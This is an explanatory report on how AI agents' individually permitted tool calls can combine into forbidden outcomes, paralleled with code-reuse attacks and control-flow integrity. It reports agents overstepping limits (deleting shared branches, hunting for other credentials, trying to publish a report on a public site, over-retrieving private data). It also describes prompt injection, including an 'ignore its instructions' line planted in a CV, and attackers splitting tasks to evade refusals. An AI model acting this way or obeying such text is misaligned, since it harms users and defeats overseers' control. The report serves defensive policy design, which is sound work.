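# How Fine Agent Permissions Must Be to Stop Allowed Steps from Adding Up to Harm

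## How permitted steps can add up to a forbidden result

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It takes a request, calls outside software, receives the result and picks the next step. The functions it can call are its tools, such as file readers, databases, web browsers and email. Since a tool can delete a file or send a message to a stranger, whoever runs the agent usually sets a permission policy, which is a set of rules that determines which calls go through. Many of these policies check one call at a time, so an agent can pass every check while the sequence of calls does what the policy was meant to prevent.

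In *ChainCaps*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a user who asks an agent to prepare an executive summary. The agent reads a salary spreadsheet, fetches industry benchmarks from the web, summarises the two together and emails the summary to a distribution list. The policy lets the agent read that spreadsheet and use the web, the summariser and email. But the salary data was for internal use only, and the agent has now included it in an outbound email. This can happen without an attacker or a malfunctioning tool.

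The email looks harmless on its own, but some of its content came from the spreadsheet three steps earlier. The model has since rewritten the figures, so a filter that searches outgoing mail for rows of the spreadsheet could easily miss them. Forbidding one of the steps outright would not help much either, because the agent needs the spreadsheet to write the report and email to deliver any report. A list of approved tools cannot express the rule that matters to the company, which covers the whole path: salary data may appear on the user's screen but may not leave in a message.

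Each of the four steps is a tool call, a single request by an agent to an outside function. A call consists of a tool name and arguments, which are values the model fills in, such as which file to open or which address to write to. According to *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026), the model first receives a specification of each tool (its name, a description and the arguments it accepts), then produces the call, then gets back the result. Many agents send their calls through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to tools. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, notes that MCP is also a convenient place to apply a policy, because a program between the agent and the tool server can inspect each call and apply rules before forwarding it. Yan also cautions that no central authority verifies that a tool's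 name and description cover everything the tool does.

In the example, the spreadsheet is a source, where data enters the workflow, and the email is a sink, an action through which data can have an outside effect. Jiang and colleagues call the transfer from one to the other "permission laundering", because data that was not permitted to leave became permitted by passing through a series of allowed calls. Harmful composition is the broader term for any sequence of individually permitted steps whose combined effect is forbidden.

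Some harmful compositions never reach a sink like email. An assistant with access to a person's calendar, location, messages and contacts may infer a relationship that none of the four reveals on its own. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) compare this to an old problem with statistical databases, where someone recovers a protected record by combining the answers to questions that are each safe to answer. They limit the comparison because a database has fixed contents and takes numerical queries, while an agent mixes changing material from many tools in natural language. The usual database remedies, auditing queries and adding noise, therefore do not carry over directly.

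Jiang and colleagues cite ChainFuzzer, a testing tool whose makers reported 365 vulnerabilities involving several tools in 19 of 20 real agent applications. Testers found these flaws by looking for them, so the count is little evidence of how often anyone has come to harm.

### Injection, split requests and overreach

Sequences like the salary report come about in different ways, and the cause affects what a policy is up against.

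One cause is prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in content that an agent will read. The outsider thereby picks the sequence of calls, and the agent makes them with its own valid credentials. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025 by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiting system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model may comply. David C argues that this flaw may never have a complete fix. A database engine can keep commands and data apart, but a language model receives both as one stream of text and predicts what comes next, with no built-in separation between them. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy",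 after the security term for a privileged program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf, and recommends limits on what the system can do that don't rely on the model.

How often injection attacks succeed now varies widely between systems. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, commissioned a test from the firm Trajectory Labs and reported the results in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The firm ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each against the coding agents available in July 2026. With permission checks switched off, attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models and 19.03% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The attackers had tuned their texts against an older Claude model and did not adapt them to each target, so a persistent attacker might achieve higher success rates than these.

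A harmful sequence can also start with a user who splits a forbidden job into pieces and asks for them one by one. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that the company believes to be Chinese state-sponsored used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against roughly thirty organisations and got into a small number of them. The operators broke the attack into small, innocent-looking tasks, hid the overall purpose from the model and told it that it was working for a legitimate security firm. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) measured the effect of splitting on seven agents. Six of them refused between 88% and 96% of harmful tasks when they saw the whole task, but between 6% and 17% when the same tasks arrived in parts. These figures measure a model's willingness to help rather than the effect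 of a permission policy, but the weakness is the same, because the researchers wiped the conversation between parts and the agent had to judge each part without seeing the others.

The third cause is overreach, where an agent goes beyond what its user asked for without anyone intending harm. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from the company's internal incident log. One agent, asked to clean up old branches (parallel lines of work in a code project), issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only local copies. Another hit a login error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other credentials. Anthropic separates overeagerness, where the agent understands the goal but takes liberties in reaching it, from honest mistakes, where it takes a shared resource for a private one. It also lists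 a model with goals of its own as a possible cause, and notes that blocking the action is the defence in every case.

Overreach can produce a result much like the salary email. In one incident that Anthropic recounts, Claude tried to upload a report to an internal drive and, when the upload failed, tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. An automated check stopped it. Agents also tend to gather more information than they need. *OverAct* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models from four families in eight privacy-sensitive domains, with no attacker present, and every model retrieved more private data than the request called for. Of the factors the study examined, the specificity of the request best predicted how severe the over-retrieval was. Giving the agent more tools also made it worse, though less than proportionally. Over-retrieval matters for composition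 because anything the agent has read can end up in what it writes next.

### What a policy can distinguish

Policy granularity is how finely a policy distinguishes between tool calls. The coarsest policies check only the name of the tool, and finer ones also check the arguments. Still finer policies use the order of calls or provenance, a record of the sources behind each value. Each kind of policy treats the salary report differently.

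| What the policy distinguishes | A rule of this kind | What happens to the salary email |
|---|---|---|
| Tool name | The agent may use email | It goes out. The only stricter rule is no email at all |
| Arguments | The agent may email company addresses only | It stops if the list contains outside addresses, and so does every harmless email to those addresses |
| Order of calls | The agent may not send outbound email after opening the salary file | It stops, and so does any unrelated outbound email later in the session |
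| Provenance | Text that draws on the salary file may not go into outbound email | It stops, and unrelated emails go out, provided the system can follow the figures through the summary |

Rules on names and arguments can be stateless, which means they check each call without regard to earlier ones. Rules on order and provenance must be stateful, because they depend on a record of what the agent has already done. If that record is reset each session, the policy cannot link reading the file in one session to sending the email in another.

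Surapani and colleagues derive a similar series of levels from least privilege, the security principle that a program should have no more authority than its job requires. For agents, they apply it to which tools are visible, whether the current step needs a tool at all, which arguments the tool receives, and how much of its output goes back to the model. (A spreadsheet tool that returned only averages would leave the agent with less to leak.) They then argue that checking single calls is not enough, using almost the same example as Jiang and colleagues, in which an agent reads a sensitive file and then sends an email. They also want a "path-aware" check, one that takes earlier reads into account. By their account, the permission systems of Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds can restrict which categories of tool an agent uses but do not take into account the sequence of earlier reads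 and writes.

How fine a rule is also depends on the tool. A rule that allows a calendar lookup permits one narrow action, while one that allows Python, a general programming language, permits any program the agent can write, so the tool's name barely distinguishes one action from another. Anthropic treats such broad rules as practically equivalent to allowing every command.

Finer policies also need more information. An argument rule about company addresses needs a list of those addresses. A provenance rule needs someone to state that the salary file is sensitive, that the summariser passes on what it receives, and that email can reach people outside the company. In some systems, someone has to write this information in a manifest and keep it correct. The manifest is a file that declares what a tool reads, what it can affect and what its output may be used for.

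### Measuring what precision costs

A policy that blocks every call prevents every harmful combination of calls, but it is useless. Researchers therefore report both the attack success rate, which is the share of attempted attacks that reach their goal, and utility, which is the share of legitimate tasks that an agent completes under a given policy. Exact definitions vary. Jiang and colleagues, for example, count a legitimate task as complete only if it finishes without breaking the policy and without an unnecessary block.

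Utility doesn't measure how often people are interrupted, so a policy can keep utility high by sending every unclear case to a human. Frequent prompts also weaken security, though less visibly. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026), a survey of 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents, cites earlier research in which users who faced too many prompts granted more permissions than they should have. Anthropic found that users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands were probably safe, so the figure doesn't show that the approvals were wrong, but someone who approves prompts that often may well have stopped reading them.

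Writing rules in advance reduces the number of prompts, but someone has to foresee the cases, write rules that a machine can apply, and revise the rules that turn out wrong. Michael and Roesner give the example of a rule that lets an agent send passport details only to recognised airlines. This rule doesn't suit a traveller who books through a specialist agency, or one who never wants to share passport details. Twelve of the 21 systems in their survey try to spare users this work, for example by accepting rules in plain English or by having a model predict them. None of the twelve has both formally defined rules and enforcement that gives the same answer every time.

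Effort is the hardest of these drawbacks to measure, and many evaluations leave it out. Surapani and colleagues ask researchers to report authoring effort and approval burden alongside attack prevention, wrongful denials and delay. Yan does something close to this in a study of 113 people without professional software backgrounds, timing how long they spent both setting rules and answering prompts. Standing rules reduced the prompts in a simulated day from 18.0 to 10.9, but once Yan counted the time spent setting them, the total saving was no longer reliable.

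### Code reuse and control-flow integrity

Software security had a version of the composition problem long before language models. Much of the world's software is written in languages such as C and C++, which do not stop a program from writing past the end of the memory reserved for a piece of data. Such a bug can cause memory corruption, in which whoever supplies the input can overwrite neighbouring memory. *SoK* (Becker, Hollick and Classen, 2024), a survey of defences in deployed systems, attributes two thirds of the security issues in large code bases to failures of memory safety.

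Besides data, the overwritten memory may hold addresses that determine where the processor continues, such as where it returns when a function finishes. In *Return-Oriented Programming*, Roemer, Buchanan and colleagues divide an attack into two tasks: diverting the program from its normal course, and giving it something harmful to run. Early attackers sent harmful machine code with their input and changed a stored address to point to it. Chip makers and operating system developers responded with a policy that a region of memory may be writable or executable but never both, so code that arrived as input would no longer run.

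Attackers therefore began reusing existing code instead of bringing their own. In 1997 a researcher known as Solar Designer suggested diverting a program to functions already in its memory, usually those in the standard C library, which nearly every Unix program loads. Roemer and colleagues, in work that first appeared in 2007 and 2008, showed that attackers didn't need whole functions. They used snippets a few instructions long, each doing one small job such as loading a value or choosing between two paths. A piece of existing code reused this way, as one step of an attack, is called a gadget. On two very different processor designs, the researchers found enough gadgets in the C library to perform any computation. The memory policy didn't block these attacks, because every snippet was legitimate code in a region marked executable. The researchers concluded that keeping malicious code out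 of a system does not prevent malicious computation. A list of approved tools has the same gap, because it restricts which tools an agent can use but not how the agent combines them.

Control-flow integrity (CFI) defends against harmful arrangements of permitted steps by letting a running program jump only to destinations that a policy allows. The policy comes from a control-flow graph, which shows the jumps, calls and returns that the program may make. Becker and colleagues draw one with four blocks of code, in which block A may call B and C. Block D might be a function that runs system commands, and the programmer never meant A to call it, so a jump from A to D must be the work of an attacker. In practice, the compiler adds a small check before each jump whose destination the program looks up in memory, because those are the jumps that memory corruption can redirect. If the graph does not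 include the jump, the program can shut itself down.

The protection then depends on how accurate the map is. No algorithm can work out exactly which destinations each jump could legitimately have in every program (the problem is undecidable), and elaborate checks slow the program down, so real systems approximate. They sort destinations into equivalence classes, sets that a CFI policy treats as interchangeable, so a jump that may reach one member of a class may reach them all. If a policy puts B, C and D in one class, the jump from A to D passes the check even though no legitimate run of the program makes it. Coarse CFI has a few classes, the same number for every program, while fine-grained CFI has many, and their number depends on the program, for instance one class for each type of function. Smaller classes leave an attacker fewer gadgets, but Becker and colleagues stress that some may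 remain.

A program can check function returns more exactly. When one function calls another, the program can record where the call came from in a protected shadow stack, then require the function to return to its actual caller. This policy is stateful, unlike a plain check of a jump against its equivalence class.

Even a perfect map would cover only the program's path through the code. In a data-only attack, the attacker changes the data a program uses while its path stays legitimate, so CFI generally cannot stop it. The salary email would also pass such a check, because the agent would follow the same path of reading a file, fetching a web page, summarising and sending to produce a harmless report.

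## Coarse control-flow integrity and the attacks that survived it

A program crashes if its control-flow graph omits a jump it needs, but an extra jump does no visible harm until an attacker uses it. Anyone who wanted CFI to run on ordinary computers therefore had good reason to allow too many jumps rather than too few, and by 2013 several teams had merged their equivalence classes until only two or three remained. They argued that this would still stop attacks built from reused code. Within two years, other researchers had shown that it did not, and that the usual way of scoring such policies could not have revealed the problem.

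### Why designers loosened the rules

Speed was one reason to make control-flow integrity (CFI) coarse. Under a precise policy, a jump with many legitimate destinations needs many comparisons each time it runs, while merging those destinations into one class leaves a single comparison. *Out Of Control* (Göktaş, Athanasopoulos and colleagues, 2014) reports that the original CFI design added up to 50% to a program's running time. When Microsoft ran a contest for new memory defences, an entry could slow programs by no more than 5% and could not break existing applications, according to lecture slides by Stephen McCamant of the University of Minnesota.

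The other reason was that most commercial software reaches its users as a finished binary, which is machine code without its source code. Compilation discards much of what a precise policy needs, such as the number and types of arguments each function takes. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Binary-Level CFI Techniques* (Vaidya and Kulkarni, 2024) explains that a guess at this information that is too broad lets attacks go undetected, while one that is too narrow raises alarms about correct behaviour. *Efficient Forward-Edge Control-Flow Integrity for COTS Binaries via Arm BTI* (Yue, Lu and colleagues, 2025) still attributes weak protection of calls and jumps in many defences for finished binaries to imprecise analysis.

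Real programs also violate the assumption that every function returns to the place that called it. Zhang and Sekar (2013), in *Control Flow Integrity for COTS Binaries*, found many such cases while building bin-CFI, a defence for compiled Linux programs. Some code uses a return instruction to jump to a new function. Error handling in C++ can return to an address that no call saved. Programs load libraries while they run, so nobody can list all the callers of a library function in advance. Zhang and Sekar wanted bin-CFI to work on software as large as Firefox and Adobe's PDF reader, which would have broken under rules that forbade these behaviours, so they chose rules loose enough to allow them all.

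### What a coarse policy allows

Göktaş and colleagues illustrate the loss with a small program. Two functions call a shared sorting routine, one passing it a comparison function for ascending order and the other passing one for descending order. Under a precise policy, the sorting routine may call only those two comparison functions, and it may return only to the instruction after one of the two calls to it.

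A coarse policy replaces both rules with much wider ones. The routine may return to the instruction after any call in the program or its libraries. Where it looks up a function to call, it may call the start of any function (in some designs, any function whose address appears somewhere in the program). Bin-CFI had two classes of allowed targets along these lines. *Practical Control Flow Integrity & Randomization for Binary Executables* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2013) describes CCFIR, a Windows defence that had three classes and a list of security-sensitive functions that looked-up calls could not reach.

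Other designs checked less often and added a rule of thumb about behaviour. Pappas, Polychronakis and Keromytis present one, kBouncer, in *Transparent ROP Exploit Mitigation Using Indirect Branch Tracing*. It uses a feature of Intel processors that records the last 16 jumps. When a program calls a Windows system function, kBouncer checks the record to confirm that each return landed just after a call. It also raises an alarm if the program has run eight stretches of code in a row with fewer than 20 instructions each, on the assumption that only attacks do this. Unlike the plain coarse policies, kBouncer therefore takes some of the program's recent history into account.

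### The evidence for coarse rules

The designers knew that their rules allowed jumps no programmer had intended. According to *Stitching the Gadgets* (Davi, Lehmann and colleagues, 2014), they argued that the rules would leave an attacker too little reachable code to perform arbitrary computation. Davi and colleagues add that nobody had produced evidence for this.

There was some evidence that coarse control-flow integrity worked. Pappas and colleagues ran kBouncer against attacks then in circulation and found that it protected every application they tested, including Internet Explorer and Adobe Reader. Zhang and Sekar tested bin-CFI with a standard collection of 850 attacks. With the ban on running injected code switched on, 140 of the attacks worked without bin-CFI and 90 worked with it. They attributed those 90 partly to how the collection was built. Bin-CFI also removed about 93% of the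 gadgets that a popular search tool could find, and the tool could not assemble any attack from the rest.

All these tests used attacks, or a tool for making attacks, designed for programs without CFI. The results show that an attacker who uses such attacks unchanged will usually fail, but they provide little evidence about one who first reads the policy and looks for gadgets it permits.

Zhang and Sekar also proposed a score for comparing policies, average indirect target reduction (AIR), and other designers took it up. An indirect jump is one whose destination the program looks up while running, and returns and looked-up calls count too. Let *n* be the number of such jumps in a program, *S* the number of places each could reach without any defence, and *T*ⱼ the set of places the policy lets jump *j* reach. Then

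AIR = (1/*n*) × Σⱼ (1 − |*T*ⱼ| / *S*)

For each jump, the formula takes the fraction of destinations that the policy removes, and then it averages those fractions over all jumps. On the Intel processors in question a jump can land on any byte, so *S* is simply the size of the code in bytes. Zhang and Sekar scored several policies on a standard set of test programs:

| Policy | Where an indirect jump may land | AIR |
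|---|---|---|
| No CFI | Any byte of code | 0% |
| Instruction boundaries | The start of any instruction | 79.27% |
| Bundles | The start of any 32-byte block | 96.04% |
| Bin-CFI | Mostly after any call, or at any function the analysis finds | 98.86% |
| CFI with help from the compiler's records | After any call, or at any function whose address the program uses | 99.13% |

They concluded from the last two rows that working without the compiler's records reduced protection very little. The second row should have made them more cautious, because a policy that lets a jump reach any instruction in the program still scores nearly 80%. The score is that high because most bytes of code fall in the middle of an instruction.

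### The 2014 attack studies

Göktaş and colleagues tested whether the remaining 2% or less of destinations was enough for an attacker. They compared bin-CFI, CCFIR and the loosest form of the original CFI proposal, and modelled CCFIR's rules because those were the strictest. They then took a real attack on Internet Explorer 8 that had won at a 2012 hacking competition and reworked it so that every jump followed those rules. The reworked attack still ran code of their choosing on Windows 7 with the system's other standard protections switched on.

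CCFIR's list of sensitive functions didn't prevent this. Windows software contains many hard-wired calls to those functions, and CFI doesn't check hard-wired calls because an attacker can't alter them. The attacker only has to reach code that goes on to make such a call. Banning a step therefore does little when other permitted steps include it.

Other widely used applications also contain gadgets that the policy would permit. Göktaş and colleagues searched six, including Firefox, Word and Adobe Reader. Internet Explorer 9 and its libraries alone held more than 300,000 such gadgets, not counting any whose code branched. Many would be useless in practice, but an attacker needs only a small fraction of them.

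Davi and colleagues worked independently and tested a broader group: kBouncer, bin-CFI, a Linux defence called ROPecker, a Windows defence called ROPGuard, and version 4.1 of EMET, a free Microsoft tool that had adopted some of the same ideas. The five differed in what they checked and when, so a critic could have argued that a combination would stop the attacks. The researchers therefore defined a hypothetical combination that used the strictest setting from any of the five for each kind of jump and for the rule about short stretches of code, and they assumed that its checks ran constantly.

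They also restricted the attacker to a single 848-kilobyte Windows library that almost every Windows program loads, and it still contained enough permitted gadgets for arbitrary computation. Davi and colleagues then modified two existing attacks, on Adobe Reader and the media player MPlayer, so that both got past the defences. They also built a demonstration on Linux against bin-CFI's rule for calls.

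Davi and colleagues tried tightening the behavioural rule by raising the cutoff for a short stretch from 20 instructions to 30 or 40, which would have caught their attack. But in each of three ordinary benchmark programs, they then counted about 20,000 function calls that came after more than ten short stretches in a row, each a potential false alarm. KBouncer would have raised fewer, since it checks only at calls to Windows system functions, but normal programs and attacks overlapped too much for a length threshold to separate them.

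Göktaş and colleagues accept that coarse CFI makes attacks harder and want designers to add checks that use information from the running program. Davi and colleagues think it does not make attacks hard enough to deter a skilled attacker, and that the gain in speed did not justify the loss of security. The evidence shows that the policy fails to do what its designers promised, but not how much it slows an attacker down, because neither group measured the extra effort.

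### The minimal-program test

Large applications like browsers give an attacker a lot of code to choose from, so coarse CFI might still protect a small program. *Control-Flow Bending* (Carlini, Barresi and colleagues, 2015) tested this with a Basic Exploitation Test. The evaluator writes the smallest realistic program that has a realistic flaw, applies the CFI policy to it, picks a goal for the attacker and checks whether the attacker can still reach it. Passing the test proves little, but a policy that fails is insecure, because a larger program can only give the attacker more code to use.

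Their program is a few dozen lines of C that read some input and print some text. One of its two bugs lets an attacker overwrite a function's return address. The other leaks the contents of memory, which reveals where the program's code is. The program also loads the standard C library.

The policy had three classes, one for each type of indirect jump. Returns and plain jumps could go to any instruction that follows a call, and looked-up calls could go to the start of any named function. Carlini and colleagues made these rules stricter than those of the published designs on which they based them, so that nobody could attribute a failure to a weak version. They then considered three goals:

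- running arbitrary code with all of the program's permissions,
- running arbitrary code inside the program but with only limited access to the operating system,
- reading secrets out of the program's memory.

| | Without CFI | With the coarse policy |
|---|---|---|
| Places an indirect jump may reach | 1,850,580 | 19,611 |
| Gadgets at those places | 128,929 | 1,462 |
| AIR | 0% | 99.06% |
| Reduction in gadgets | 0% | 98.86% |

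The defence is excellent by either score, but all three goals were still achievable. The researchers needed five of the 1,462 gadgets that survived. All five were in the C library, so the result does not depend on anything specific to the test program. Results were similar for variants of the program in which the bug corrupted a jump or a call instead of a return.

The test used 32-bit Linux and software from around 2012, and the exact counts would differ on another system. But one small program that the policy fails to protect is enough to support the argument.

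### Why the score missed it

Carlini and colleagues use an example to explain why AIR fails. A program with 10 MB of executable code has about 10 million bytes, each a possible destination. A policy with an AIR of 99% leaves 1% of them, or 100,000, and even an AIR of 99.9% would leave 10,000. An attack needs a handful of gadgets, and an attacker can usually find them by searching far fewer than 100,000 destinations.

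The score is also a percentage of program size, so a program ten times larger with the same AIR leaves ten times as many destinations. Adding a large block of code that no indirect jump may enter raises *S* and improves the AIR, even though the attacker can still use all the same destinations as before.

A high average can also hide an unrestricted jump. If a program has 1,000 indirect jumps, of which 999 can reach exactly one destination each and the last can reach every byte of the program, its AIR is about 99.9%. Attackers look for the weakest jump, and an attacker whose bug corrupts that last one faces no restriction on it.

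The score also counts every destination as equally valuable. In the minimal program, about 7.0% of permitted destinations held a gadget before the coarse policy was applied, and about 7.5% did afterwards. The policy had removed destinations with and without gadgets at nearly the same rate, which is understandable, since its designers chose the rules for speed and compatibility.

Thinning of this sort does little to hinder an attacker because gadgets are reusable and redundant. Arbitrary computation takes a few kinds of small operation, and an attacker who has one working gadget for each can reuse it as often as necessary. Suppose an attack needs five kinds of gadget and the program contains 1,000 of each. A policy that removes 99% of them at random leaves about ten of each kind, and the chance that any kind disappears completely is roughly 1 in 4,600. If the program had started with 100 of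 each kind, the same policy would eliminate at least one kind about nine times in ten. Real policies do not remove gadgets at random, but the example shows that the score does not measure whether the surviving gadgets still cover everything the attacker needs.

Removing a whole kind of operation can therefore matter more than removing nine tenths of all gadgets. Zhang and Sekar noticed that the gadgets their search tool still found under bin-CFI lacked useful arithmetic, which is a much better reason for confidence than the 93% reduction. But the tool searched for the short gadgets attackers favoured at the time. The 2014 studies searched for whatever the policy permitted, including longer and clumsier code, and found enough for an attack. To show that an operation is missing, a search must cover every permitted step and also consider the steps in combination, since several can together produce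 an operation that none performs alone.

### What replaced the score, and where coarse rules remain

AIR remained in use after the critique. *Lockdown* (2014), a CFI system for finished binaries, had used a variant of it as "the sole metric for CFI strength", though it acknowledged that stopping one attack does not show that a flaw is safe. Mathias Payer worked on Lockdown and, a year later, was one of the critics in *Control-Flow Bending*. In 2018 *HCIC*, a hardware design, still cited a reduction of more than 99.8% as a sign that it removed almost all indirect targets. HCIC allows each return only one destination, which is far stricter than bin-CFI's rule for returns, but this changes the AIR score by only about one percentage point.

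Several later measures try to do better. *Analyzing Control Flow Integrity with LLVM-CFI* (2019) reports absolute numbers of destinations rather than averages, and links those destinations to the gadgets an attacker could reach from them. Vaidya and Kulkarni, reviewing the field in 2024, found that most measures were still relative. They also object to counting the destinations a policy permits without checking whether they are the right ones. Their method compares the destinations a policy permits when working from a finished binary with those it would permit with the source code. This catches wrongly blocked jumps as well as wrongly allowed ones, but it measures only accuracy. A policy can match its source-code version exactly and still permit enough jumps for an attack. Carlini and colleagues doubt that any single number can measure how secure a policy is, because what counts as a successful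 attack depends on the attacker's goal.

Coarse rules are still in use, now in hardware. On recent Intel processors, a feature called Indirect Branch Tracking requires every indirect call or jump to land on a special marker instruction, and the Linux kernel has switched it on by default since version 6.2. Gaidis, Gabbay and colleagues, in *NOPoutNG*, call this protection "fundamentally coarse-grained" because any such jump may land on any marker. In their example, a C library offers 1,664 functions to other programs, and the database server Redis uses 233 of them. All 1,664 carry the marker, so an attacker who controls a jump inside Redis can reach functions that Redis never calls. Their remedy withholds the marker from a library function until there is evidence that the program uses it, which cuts the number of markers by up to 86%. That figure again measures the share of destinations removed,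 so it does not show which attacks the remaining markers still permit.

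## Fine-grained control-flow integrity and the value of remembering past calls

The coarse policies failed because their equivalence classes were too large. Fine-grained CFI makes the classes smaller by using more information about each jump. In 2015 two research groups tested how much protection this could give. One attacked the best map of permitted jumps that an analysis tool could then produce for a large server. The other assumed a perfect map and looked at what an attacker could do using only the jumps it permitted. Both found attacks that worked. The second result matters more for policy design because it shows that part of the weakness comes from judging each jump separately, which a better map cannot fix.

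### Grouping functions by type

In C and C++, a function's type consists of the kinds of value it accepts and the kind it returns. When a program looks up a function to call, the code usually shows which type the programmer expected, so the compiler can restrict the call to functions of that type. *A Practical Guideline and Taxonomy to LLVM's Control Flow Integrity* (Houy, Kreyssig et al., 2025) describes how this works in LLVM, a widely used set of compiler tools. The compiler puts all functions of the same type into one equivalence class, so a call meant for a function that takes a number can no longer reach one that takes a file name.

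A rule based on types is far stricter than one that allows calls to the start of any function, but functions with quite different purposes often share a type. *Control-Flow Integrity* (Burow, Carr and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of two functions, foo and bar, that each take one whole number and return nothing. One branch of the program looks up foo and calls it, and the other does the same with bar. Anyone reading the code can tell which function belongs in which branch, but a rule based on types allows either function in either branch.

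Mirzazade farkhani, Jafari and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Type-based Control Flow Integrity*, counted such accidental matches in 14 C programs protected by RAP, a CFI system that checks types. They sorted intended destinations from unintended ones by hand because no automatic method could give a reliable list. In the web server Nginx, they found 3,512 unintended pairs of a call and a destination that passed the type check. These pairs led to 319 different functions. Three small programs with few looked-up calls had no such pairs.

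The researchers found that few of the extra destinations were dangerous in themselves, because functions that could, for example, start another program rarely had the same type as a call an attacker could redirect. But many ordinary functions call other functions, and some of those chains end in a dangerous function. Mirzazade farkhani and colleagues used such chains to take over Nginx and the mail server Exim with the type check on, although they used a debugger to imitate the memory bug a real attacker would need. CCFIR's list of sensitive functions had failed for the same reason a few years earlier.

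Type checks do stop some real attacks. Houy and colleagues took four programs with known flaws, compiled them with LLVM's checks and ran public exploits against them. The checks blocked two exploits, against the administration tool sudo and the speech synthesiser eSpeak NG, because each replaced a function's address with one that failed the type check. The other two exploits, which only made their targets crash, still worked. Like the early tests of coarse CFI, these tests used attacks written without the defence in mind. Houy and colleagues accept that someone might devise a different exploit for the two flaws that CFI appeared to cover.

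### Why program analysis allows too much

To build a more precise map, the compiler must work out which functions each variable could refer to when the program runs. It can only approximate the answer, and *Control Jujutsu* (Evans, Long and colleagues, 2015) explains that researchers favour analyses that err by including too many destinations.

The number of extra destinations in the map depends on which distinctions the analysis makes. It can treat calls to the same function from different places separately or lump them together, track each field of a data record or treat the record as one item, and follow the order of statements or ignore it. Each distinction makes the map more accurate, but making all three can take too long on a large program. Evans and colleagues chose DSA, an analysis that makes the first two. It was the only publicly available tool they knew of that did so and could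 handle software the size of the Apache web server.

Even so, DSA lost much of its precision on all four servers they tried:

| Server | Lines of code | Records whose fields DSA merged | Functions in the largest group that DSA believed could call each other in a circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apache | 272,000 | 51.3% | 110 |
| Nginx | 123,000 | 10.8% | 38 |
| vsftpd | 16,000 | 70.5% | 255 |
| BIND | 462,000 | 41.2% | 1,023 |

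The last column matters because DSA stops distinguishing between callers inside such a circle, and some of the circles may not exist in the real program.

Much of the trouble came from good engineering in Apache. Apache lets add-on modules register functions to run at certain points, and it stores all these functions using the same general-purpose routines. As a result, DSA lost track of which functions went into which list and added calls to the map that Apache never makes. These false calls created false circles, which made DSA even less precise and led to more false calls.

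Evans and colleagues then assumed perfect enforcement of the resulting map, with as many equivalence classes as it needed and a shadow stack to protect returns. They could still make both Apache and Nginx run programs of their choice, using only calls that the map permitted. The attack on Nginx worked even though DSA had merged relatively little of its data. Checking types as well would not have solved the problem. In BIND, which translates internet names into addresses, three looked-up calls and 252 functions share a single type, though some of those functions may be intended destinations.

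Analysis has improved since then. Many servers settle which modules they will use while starting up, and *PhaseSeed* (2025) uses what a server does during startup to analyze the rest of the program. On most of the servers tested, it identified the destinations of looked-up calls 43% to 92.6% more precisely than a standard analysis did. But the gain was marginal for the encryption library MbedTLS, where PhaseSeed had to treat every encryption and decryption function as a valid destination for every looked-up call.

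The average can also improve while the worst cases stay the same. Burow and colleagues compared several settings of one CFI system on a benchmark built from the Perl language. Under the finer settings, the largest classes were still about as big as the typical class under the coarsest setting. They also recorded where looked-up calls went while the benchmark programs ran, and in several programs some calls went to many destinations. Even a perfect map would leave a large class for those calls.

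### The strictest policy without memory

Carlini and colleagues had already defeated coarse CFI with their minimal-program test, but they wanted a result that did not depend on the quality of the analysis. They defined fully precise static CFI, an idealised policy that allows a jump from one instruction to another only if some legitimate run of the program makes that jump. Conceptually, one could derive this policy by starting with any overly permissive map of allowed jumps and deleting jumps until deleting another would break the program.

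This policy is the limit for any policy that keeps no record of earlier steps. Write (*i*, *j*) for a jump from instruction *i* to instruction *j*, and let

*E* = {(*i*, *j*) : at least one legitimate run jumps from *i* to *j*}

A stateless policy checks each jump on its own, so it is equivalent to a list of permitted pairs. If the list omits any pair in *E*, some legitimate run will fail. Any stateless policy that doesn't break the program must therefore permit all of *E*, and fully precise static CFI permits exactly *E*.

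Carlini and colleagues know of no way to build such a policy, since nobody can compute *E* for a realistic program. The policy is still useful to study because an attack that uses only jumps in *E* will also get past every other stateless policy that leaves the program working, including any not yet invented.

In a control-flow bending attack, the attacker changes the program's course, but every jump stays within the policy, even if no legitimate run would make those jumps in that order. *FineIBT* (2023), a later CFI design, still allows this kind of bending within an equivalence class. Fully precise static CFI has no errors in its map of allowed jumps, but attackers can still bend the program's course because it keeps no record of past calls.

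Suppose functions A and C both call function B, which might be a routine for copying text. B should return to whichever function called it. The return to A and the return to C each occur in some legitimate run, so both belong to *E* and a stateless policy has to allow both.

| What happens | Does a legitimate run do this? | Fully precise static CFI | With a shadow stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calls B, B returns to A | Yes | Allows it | Allows it |
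| C calls B, B returns to C | Yes | Allows it | Allows it |
| A calls B, B returns to C | No | Allows it | Stops it |
| C calls B, B returns to A | No | Allows it | Stops it |

In the third row, an attacker has overwritten B's return address, so the program enters B from A but returns to C, which might be part of an administrative routine that A should not reach. A more accurate map would not help, because the call from A to B and the return from B to C are each correct in some run. Only the combination is wrong, and a policy that checks the return without a record of the caller cannot detect it.

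The problem grows quickly with the number of callers. If a program calls B from *k* places, there are *k* × *k* ways to pair a call with a return, but only *k* are legitimate. With 100 callers, 9,900 of the 10,000 permitted pairs are wrong. Carlini and colleagues mention C's standard function for reserving memory as an example, since large programs call it from a huge number of places.

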